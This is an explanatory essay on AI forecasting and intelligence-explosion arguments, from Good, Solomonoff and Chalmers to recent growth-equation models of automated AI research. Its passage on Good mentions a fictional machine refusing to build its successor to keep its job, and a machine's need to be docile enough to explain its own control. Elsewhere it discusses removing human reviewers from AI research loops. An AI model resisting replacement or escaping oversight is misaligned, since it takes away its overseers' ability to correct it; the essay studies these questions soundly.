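A straight line between the last two rows reaches an overall probability of 50% in about 2057. This calculation combines median answers to separate questions, so the result may not match any individual expert's forecast.

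### Asking what a panel will say

The AGI question is whether panellists will agree that AGI exists, not whether it will exist. An earlier LEAP question took this approach further and caused confusion. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

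Critics on an online forum pointed out that these are different quantities. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. She also thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if it happens and, mistakenly, with 20% probability if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36,

or 36%, even though her own forecast is 23%. The actual question was further still from a forecast of progress, because it asked for a share of votes. An answer of 30% could come from someone who is sure that three in ten panellists will choose "rapid", or from someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that all of them will.

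At least one participant admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too. The institute corrected its wording. Critics also objected that even the "slow" description included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, so panellists who expected less had no suitable option.

The institute asked about the panel's votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count votes. The institute can therefore score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Choosing the panel in advance deals with the problem of the disputed milestones, but a forecast of the panel's decision also includes the forecaster's opinion of the panel.

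The AGI question is clearer, since it calls for a probability and has a detailed definition. But panellists could recognise AGI too late or declare it too early, which would shift the date in the forecast. The institute has also planned LEAP surveys only until 2028, so somebody would have to assemble another panel to settle a forecast for 2050.

### Metaculus

Metaculus users forecast the arrival of AGI directly, and they can change their forecasts at any time. Their dates are much earlier than LEAP's. In 2020 they estimated that AGI was about 50 years away, but by December 2024 they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2031, according to 80,000 Hours's review of expert forecasts. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a later date of October 2032, and August 2028 for a weaker standard of general AI.

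The date for AGI therefore moved later by a year or more during a period of rapid progress, and remained roughly six years away. Forecasters who had expected AGI in 2031 may already have assumed very rapid progress, so they could reasonably move their date later if some part of it was slower than they expected. But the forecast was not reliable in 2020, since the date moved earlier by decades in four years, and the small recent changes don't show that it has become reliable.

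Metaculus's forecast of 2032 is about 25 years earlier than the overall 50% year implied by LEAP's experts. The robotics condition in the Metaculus question should make its date later, so it can't explain the difference. LEAP's standard is stricter in other ways, because it requires top-tenth performance in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. The forecasters also differ. LEAP's organisers recruited experts from several fields, whereas anyone can answer a Metaculus question, which may attract people who already expect AGI soon.

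### Do short-term errors mean the long-term dates are wrong?

Forecasters who underestimated AI in mathematics and programming may also be giving dates for human-level AI that are too late, but that doesn't follow directly from their underestimates.

A definition such as HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the last task they learn. If Tᵢ is the year in which machines master task i, then

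T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

Suppose a forecaster expects machines to master programming in 2035, competition mathematics in 2040 and electrical wiring in 2060. She therefore expects them to have mastered all three by 2060. If machines master programming and mathematics ten years early, she was badly wrong about both, but her date for all three is still 2060 unless she also changes her forecast for wiring. The laundry forecast suggests that the early successes may not give her much reason to change it.

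Benchmarks are also easier than the work they are supposed to represent. A benchmark problem has a definite answer, and AI companies can train their systems on thousands of similar problems. Jobs involve vague instructions and mistakes that may go unnoticed for months. Armstrong and Sotala made a related distinction between progress that needs only steady work, which people can often predict fairly well, and progress that needs a new idea, which nobody knows how to predict. If human-level AI still needs a new idea, even perfect forecasts of benchmark scores would not reveal when someone will have it.

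On the other hand, the errors probably have a common cause. Forecasters in 2022 did not expect language models to improve so quickly on so many tests, and those who underestimated that progress probably underestimated progress toward human-level AI too. Superforecasters have since changed their long-term forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. Their 2026 LEAP answers imply at least a 40% chance that most panellists will say so by 2050. The questions differ, but the increase is still large enough to take seriously.

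The short-term record is therefore a reason to move the older long-term dates somewhat earlier and to treat all of them as very uncertain. It doesn't show how much earlier to move them, because the Putnam forecast was off by 25 years and the poker forecast by less than one, and nobody knows which of these the HLMI forecast will resemble.

The argument from the last task also assumes that mastering one task doesn't help machines master the others. In the example, machines that mastered programming ten years early might speed up AI research enough to master wiring sooner too.

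## I. J. Good's argument that machines would design better machines

People who expect AI to speed up its own development usually rely on an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1959 and expanded in 1965. Both versions are only a few sentences long and leave out a step, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and the philosopher David Chalmers later tried to supply. Most of the serious objections concern that step.

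### Good's two papers

Good first made the argument in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the text is about nerve cells and the perceptron, an early design for a machine that learns to recognise shapes. Near the end, Good suggested that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, "can be put to work designing an even better machine". At that point, he thought, an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, people would no longer need to work, and the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

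Good expected this to happen suddenly. He thought an artificial brain would probably be of little use until it neared a "critical size", so people would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He seems to have been wrong about that, because companies found uses for AI programs long before any program could design its own successor. He also guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, if anyone built one within a century. That gives a range of 1972 to 1989.

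The better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, from 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

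1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. People will set it to this work, or it will take up the work itself.
5. Each new machine will be enough of an improvement, and will come soon enough, for progress to accelerate without soon stopping.
6. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion.

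Good thought it "more probable than not" that all this would happen in the twentieth century. Step 3 follows from his definition. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than itself. But this guarantees only one improvement. Step 3 would still be true if the machine took fifty years to design a successor 1% better, and that successor could not improve on itself. The explosion depends on step 5, for which Good gave no argument.

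Good did defend step 4. He had read a science-fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job, and he replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead by acquiring new equipment. He also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when people could make human brains in the usual way. Good thought this overlooked the intelligence explosion. He believed that if a machine of ordinary human intelligence were possible, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent.

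Good concluded that people would never have to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers sometimes drop this condition, as Chalmers does when he quotes the passage. The condition affects only whether people could safely stop inventing, because an uncooperative machine could also set off an intelligence explosion. It is hard to satisfy, since people would have to trust the machine's advice about controlling it before they knew how to control it.

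### What Good predicted and what he recommended

Neither paper contains the advice that the machines' first task should be to design better machines, although people often attribute it to Good. That advice doesn't follow from predicting that people will use machines for this purpose, or even from recommending that they do.

In his 1959 lecture, Good predicted that machines would design machines, but he did not recommend it. He wanted people to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". His only advice about pace in the lecture favoured a slower transition. He thought that simulating intelligence on ordinary computers was especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

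The 1965 paper opens with a sentence that is much closer to a recommendation: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good offered little support for this beyond remarking that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Someone had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that it might instead do enormous harm, since it might make people redundant.

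Good predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, but he did not say which task such a machine should do first. The only task he set as a condition was explaining how to control the machine. To conclude from his argument that AI should first design better AI, one must also assume that an intelligence explosion would be good, that it would be better sooner, and that no other task, including control, should come first.

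### Solomonoff's calculation

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, came closer to giving that advice. He imagined a machine that could solve problems about as well as a person in a few fields, and wrote that people would "at first want to emphasize" mathematics and science, especially computer science. He reasoned that artificial computer scientists would make computing cheaper, so people could afford more of them.

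At the time, the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the speed of this improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, and wrote two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including its artificial members, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. In the first equation, the same spending adds more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the number of researchers grows. A is about 0.17, which makes x double every four years when c is 1, every two years when c is 2, and every year when c is 4.

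In this model, c becomes infinite within a finite time. This takes about 11 years if a year's spending would buy a tenth of the original research community at starting prices, 4.6 years with ten times that spending, and 21.5 years with a tenth of it. The date is not very sensitive to spending, since a hundredfold increase shortens the wait by less than a factor of five.

Solomonoff thought the community's capacity would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He did not expect it to become infinite, because infinities in science, he wrote, usually mean that the equations have stopped applying. His cost estimates also imply that the 11 years would run from about 2025 to 2036, if someone had written the program by 2025 and the period began once the hardware cost about $100 million. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000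 such machines would cost $100 billion. Halving every four years would bring that down to about $100 million by 2025.

This calculation gives a reason for step 5 even if artificial researchers are no better than human ones, as long as they are cheap and numerous. But the model assumes that A stays constant, so the same research effort always produces the same percentage improvement. Solomonoff knew that past gains had depended on new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits. For undiscovered technologies, he admitted, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

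### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that critics could see exactly what they had to deny. He used AI to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ for one more intelligent than any human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
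3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. There will therefore be AI++ before too long.

By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades. These timescales make his conclusion much easier to defend than a prediction of a sudden explosion. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, but he gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

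Chalmers's second premise depends on what he called an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Whole brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But if people produced AI by machine learning, they could probably improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers thought that even a non-extendible method would help researchers find an extendible one.

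The third premise fills the gap in Good's argument. To support it, Chalmers needs his "proportionality thesis", that a system's skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion to its own intelligence. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than those people, even though each one improves on its predecessor.

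Constant gains don't determine how quickly machines would improve either. If each generation took ten years, 49 of them would take almost five centuries. Chalmers expected later generations to come faster because the machines would run on much faster hardware than brains.

These calculations assume that intelligence has a natural scale. Chalmers conceded that the argument could succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he also gave a version that doesn't mention intelligence. This version requires some ability, perhaps programming, that lets a system build successors with proportionately more of the same ability. It also requires that other abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, increase along with the first.

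Every premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers listed these defeaters together with ways in which the ability itself might fall short:

| Possible obstacle | How it would prevent an explosion | Chalmers's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | Human intelligence is near the maximum | It would be surprising if evolution had just reached the limit |
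| Failure to take off | People can't design anything more intelligent than themselves | They can probably imitate brains and then improve on them |
| Diminishing returns | Each gain is smaller than the last | Small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design |
| Weak correlation | Machines get better at design and little else | Better designers could build systems that have the other abilities |
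| Disaster or shortage | War, or a lack of energy or money, stops the work | War could stop it, but energy would probably last for many generations of machines |
| Motivation | People or machines choose not to continue, or someone stops them | This is the most likely defeater |

On motivation, Chalmers recalled asking cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether their government might try to prevent AI more intelligent than people. They thought it wouldn't, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. His list also implies that the prediction depends partly on whether people accept the recommendation. The explosion might never happen if enough people became convinced that machines should not design their successors, and acted on that belief.

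### Whether intelligence depends on its environment and tools

The AI researcher François Chollet objects that intelligence depends on its environment and tools. A scientist solves problems with a brain, but also with language, education, instruments and other people's published work. If much of the ability to design machines comes from these outside resources, a machine with a better "brain" won't necessarily be a proportionately better designer. This objection challenges the proportionality thesis, and so step 5, as well as the assumption in Good's definition that intelligence belongs to a machine on its own. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the related argument that many of Alan Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing, yet much less capable of designing intelligent systems.

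One reply is that machines could improve their tools and surroundings too. Good expected his machine to have a large computer and a vast store of information, and to need teaching much as a child does. Solomonoff's calculation concerns a whole research community rather than a single mind. Surroundings also can't fully explain intelligence, since a chimpanzee brought up among people doesn't become an engineer. Chollet himself later defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and experience, a definition Thorstad cites. By that definition, two machines with the same tools and training could still differ in intelligence, and the more intelligent one might well do better AI research.

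Good's argument still holds despite this objection, but progress would be slower if a better machine needs new laboratories, chips or data before it can design its successor.

### Whether machines could do without people

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (October 2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman argues that present systems come nowhere near the process Good described. He accepts that some programs improve parts of the machinery they learn with. AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some that its developers use to train its underlying language model. But people chose the objectives, and he considers this radically different from a self-sustaining process. He compares it to attempts to create life from simple chemicals, in which chemists have made many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another.

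Klainerman also doubts that optimising towards a fixed objective could have produced calculus or quantum mechanics. As an objection to Good, this concerns premise 1, because a machine that couldn't invent new concepts would not surpass humans in every intellectual activity and so wouldn't be ultraintelligent. If someone did build a machine that could invent them, the objection would be no reason to doubt the later steps.

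Solomonoff's version is less vulnerable to this objection because his research community contains both people and machines. Progress can accelerate whenever machines add enough to the total effort, even if people still supply the most original ideas. But if AI research regularly needs ideas that only people can provide, it can't progress much faster than people think of them.

### Whether improvements get harder to find

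Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes step 5. He rejects the hypothesis that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude, and he thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence.

Thorstad's most important reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where people catch the easy fish first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Similarly, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind this fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues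 that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help much, because the difficulty lies mainly in the problems, not in the people working on them.

This evidence counts directly against Solomonoff's assumption that A is constant. If A fell eighteenfold while the community stayed the same size, the doubling time would lengthen from four years to 72.

Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If machines made nine tenths of a calculation instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the calculation would finish only ten times faster. He also cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. The ratings are weak evidence because their scale is logarithmic. In chess, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by about ten, so a linear rise in rating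 is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had conceded this problem of scale.

Chalmers defended proportional gains very briefly, pointing out that a modest difference in ability between Turing and an average person had made the difference between producing a computer and producing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and can't show that gains will stay proportional through many generations of machines. Thorstad is right, and this leaves the proportionality thesis with almost no evidence. The thesis had received little attention before his objection, and in 2012 Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had concentrated on it.

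Progress can still accelerate when problems get harder. Chips kept improving while research productivity fell, because companies put far more people and money into the work. If machines did the research, each improvement to them could add to the research effort. Progress would accelerate if that effort grew faster than the difficulty, and slow down if it didn't. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of an intelligence explosion already include falling research productivity. Chalmers had also noted that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the same effects as an explosion.

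Thorstad concedes that falling productivity may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. This leaves room for an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, in which AI makes years of progress within months, even if the acceleration soon ends. Its length would depend on how fast improvements become harder to find, but even a short burst could bring human-level AI forward by many years if it began when machines were already close to that level. The evidence therefore doesn't justify Good's "unquestionably", but it doesn't rule out a temporary acceleration.

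## Models of how fast self-improvement would go

Even if ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad objects, the machines' research effort could grow faster than the difficulty. Economists compare the two with a standard equation, which several groups have recently applied to AI software. Their central estimates imply that progress would accelerate once machines did all the research, but are uncertain enough to allow the opposite. The simplest form of the equation also leaves out the computing power that research needs.

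### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues start from an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

- A is software efficiency, or how much AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. (Solomonoff used the same letter for a constant.) dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- R is research effort, the amount of work that people and machines put into improving the software.
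- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings improvements twice as fast. It is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. If β is 0, the same effort always produces the same percentage improvement, which was Solomonoff's assumption. If β is 1, the same effort produces ever smaller percentage improvements.

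Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, R^λ / A^β. If people do all the research, the growth rate falls as A rises unless companies keep hiring.

Now suppose that machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so R is proportional to A. Improvements might instead make each system more capable without making it cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues assume that research effort then rises in step with A too, though they admit that this is questionable. Either way, replacing R with A gives

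growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, and slows down if it is smaller. The ratio r = λ/β expresses the same condition, since r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. It also has a practical meaning: when cumulative research input doubles, efficiency doubles r times.

As an example, let β be 1 and let the first doubling of efficiency take one year. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). At r = 1.2 this is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. The total time is

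1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + 0.66 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7 years,

however many doublings there are. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

| Doublings | Efficiency relative to the start | Years at r = 0.7 | Years at r = 1 | Years at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 times | 7.9 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 30 | 10 | 5.8 |
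| 20 | about 1 million times | 273 | 20 | 7.2 |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | Never | 7.7 |

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.5, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 0.93 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together would take about 15 years.

### Why progress would not become infinite

At r = 1.2, the fiftieth doubling in the example would take about ten hours. The software would by then be more than 500 trillion times as efficient as at the start, and there is no reason to think so much improvement is possible. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches physical and computational limits. They also point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that chip speed is limited. Economists have mostly tested these equations on technologies that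 improved by a few percent a year, so the tests are weak evidence about growth many times faster.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, adds that progress can't become infinite in a finite time if each generation of AI takes a fixed time to produce the next, however large the improvements are. With three months per generation, there are only 40 generations in ten years. But if the first generation takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. Infinite progress in a finite time therefore requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero, which no real laboratory could achieve.

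A value of r slightly above 1 saves a lot of time only if efficiency can double many times before r drops below 1. The table shows that r = 1.2 saves only about a year compared with steady growth if it lasts for five doublings, but almost 13 years if it lasts for twenty.

### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's influential *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating after full automation of AI R&D, even without more chips. Their argument depends on that automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites their work among studies that found no self-sustaining acceleration in software without a further feedback loop, such as AI contributing to research.

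Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI in 2025. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. At that rate, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times before progress is ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months for the first doubling, based on recent progress, and round up to nine doublings:

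4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about 18 months, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks. By the same method, with β = 1, it would take about 31 months to reach that pace at r = 1.2 and 9 months at r = 1.9. The central estimates therefore all lead to a rapid speed-up, if r stays constant and nothing else slows the research.

The inputs are questionable. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers often duplicate each other's work. Computing power grew quickly over the same period, and the estimate may credit researchers with gains that came from more chips. Chan and colleagues warn of this problem, noting for example that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power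 and fairly small ones when they don't. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than the historical data suggest.

Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better use of tools. They also count researchers without adjusting for quality, although one brilliant researcher may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a subfield, which could bias r either way. They also measured how much less computing it takes to train a system. The number of artificial researchers depends more directly on how much less it takes to run one, and nobody knows whether r is similar for both.

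In another 2025 paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden then asked how fast and how big the explosion would be. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson and Houlden also relied mainly on trends in how efficiently AI systems reach a given level of performance. The project's forecasters prefer to measure "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, because they expect it to drive most of the acceleration.

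The calculation from today's pace leaves out the arrival of the artificial workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a day of expert research takes about 500,000. That would be enough for 20 million artificial researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error, assuming that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, so their workforce would grow at least a thousandfold. With λ = 1.40, the equation implies that progress would immediately become about 16,000 times as fast. Chan and colleagues don't claim this. It isn't credible, because all those researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

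### Amdahl's law

Thorstad's point that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

total gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI speeds up 80% of the research process. If it does that part ten times as fast, the whole process becomes about 3.6 times as fast. If it does that part instantly, the whole process becomes five times as fast (1/0.2), and no further improvement in the AI can increase that. An AI programmer that writes code in seconds doesn't help much if its human manager takes a day to approve each experiment.

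The maximum speedup rises as machines take over more of the work, from fivefold when 80% is automated to twentyfold at 95%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gives competing companies ever stronger reasons to remove the remaining people. It cites Anthropic's statement that sessions of its Claude models spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's formula, those sessions could finish in a fifth of the time if they didn't have to wait. But people presumably catch some mistakes when they respond, so the work might also get worse without them.

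Self-improvement may be limited by algorithms that AI can't improve, rather than by tasks that people do. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system whose efficiency depends on two kinds of algorithm, only one of which AI can improve. If each kind accounts for half of the system's computation, eliminating one half only doubles the system's efficiency. Some algorithms also have a maximum efficiency. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. They therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves whatever it can and progress then slows.

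These limits might not stop an explosion if machines learn the remaining tasks quickly enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, models several research sectors that make one another more productive, along with an economic feedback loop in which higher output pays for further research. In the model, automating both software and hardware research fast enough can produce explosive growth, even with some bottlenecks. This shows what could happen in principle, but researchers have no good data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate.

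### Whether research can progress without more chips

AI researchers test ideas by training and running systems, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Machines could do the work of many more researchers without adding any chips for those experiments.

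If research effort were the square root of the number of researchers multiplied by the number of experiments, a hundred times as many researchers running the same number of experiments would produce only ten times the effort. Research effort would then rise with the square root of A, and progress would accelerate only if r, measured as before, were above 2. None of Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates of r is that high.

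Better software could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's 2025 report points out that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If a company can learn enough from experiments of a fixed size, doubling efficiency lets it run twice as many on the same chips. The numbers of researchers and experiments in the square-root formula would then both grow in proportion to A, and r would again need to exceed only 1.

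But experiments may have to grow along with the systems they are meant to improve. Suppose researchers can trust an idea only after it works in a training run 1% as large as the biggest one. When efficiency doubles, the company can train a more capable system on its chips, but a 1% experiment still uses 1% as much computing as the main run, so the company can't run any more experiments than before. The disagreement about computing power is therefore largely about whether small experiments can predict what works at large scale.

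Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied the problem in 2025. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data imply no software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They consider it unclear whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers already use very small training runs to predict some results of large ones, and AI systems doing research might find better ways to do this.

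Whitfill and Wu used changes in relative prices to estimate how easily companies can substitute researchers for computing power. If companies hire more people and buy less computing when chips become relatively expensive, a larger workforce can make up for a shortage of chips to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The best test would be for companies to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with twice both. The results of either would be easy to understand, and we would learn more about an intelligence explosion from them than from refining r further.

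### Training time and data

Large training runs can take three months or more. Even if each generation of AI had to wait for a full run, progress could become much faster for a while. A company making progress at ten times today's pace would put two and a half years' worth of improvements into each three-month run. But because the runs couldn't get shorter, each one would have to add more improvement than the last for progress to keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could instead improve an existing system repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, or use more efficient methods to reach the same ability sooner. It is unclear how far either approach can go.

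Training also needs data. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems now generate their own attempts at problems and learn from the ones that succeed. The same method works for much of AI research, where a system can test a change and see whether it helps. It works less well in biology, where an experiment may take weeks and give an ambiguous result.

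AI progress could accelerate in some skills but not in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so an explosion in software research might do little to make HLMI arrive sooner.

### How strong the feedback is now

All the calculations with r assume that machines already do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could sustain its own acceleration while people still do part of it. For this, three numbers have to multiply to more than 1:

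return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It serves the same purpose as r, but counts computing power as part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, so the ratio is 1.

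They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. In past data, doubling training compute raised the index by about 4.5 points, which makes the third number 6.5 in the formula's units. They assume better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The condition is then 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%.

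To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Early in that period there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. By this estimate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a little under 50%, but acceleration can sustain itself only if research effort also doubles. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold productivity gain over those 16 points.

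The true figure was probably below 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research also depends on things other than their labour. But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, and the threshold varies with them if research effort still triples every year:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
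|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. That estimate covers all the methods used to build an AI system, while the tripling that Cunningham and colleagues use covers only the main training stage. So their result is a reasonable best guess, but it can't rule out that AI crossed the threshold some time ago. They also think the gain per point is rising, which an average over 16 points would hide.

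Chan and colleagues rely on this work when they conclude that productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They argue that a software-driven explosion is consistent with the evidence, has a coherent mechanism, and deserves urgent attention from governments. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Their agreement is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't add much to the quantitative evidence, which comes from a small group of researchers who often work together. Davidson, for instance, co-wrote this paper and three of the studies it builds on.

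In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report median answers of 20% from experts and 8% from superforecasters.

### From assumptions to dates

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which used estimates of the brain's computing power, had a median of 2050 for human-level AI. In 2023 Davidson combined the same kind of estimate with a feedback loop, in which machines that took over some AI research tasks sped up the research that would automate the rest. He estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of these tasks to automating all of them. With his preferred settings, the model gave 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, because both computing power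 and algorithms have improved faster than he expected.

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, replaced the brain with trends in what AI systems can do. Its model, published in December 2025, has three stages:

1. AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The project calls such a system an Automated Coder.
2. AI acquires the research taste of the best human researcher, and can then do all AI research.
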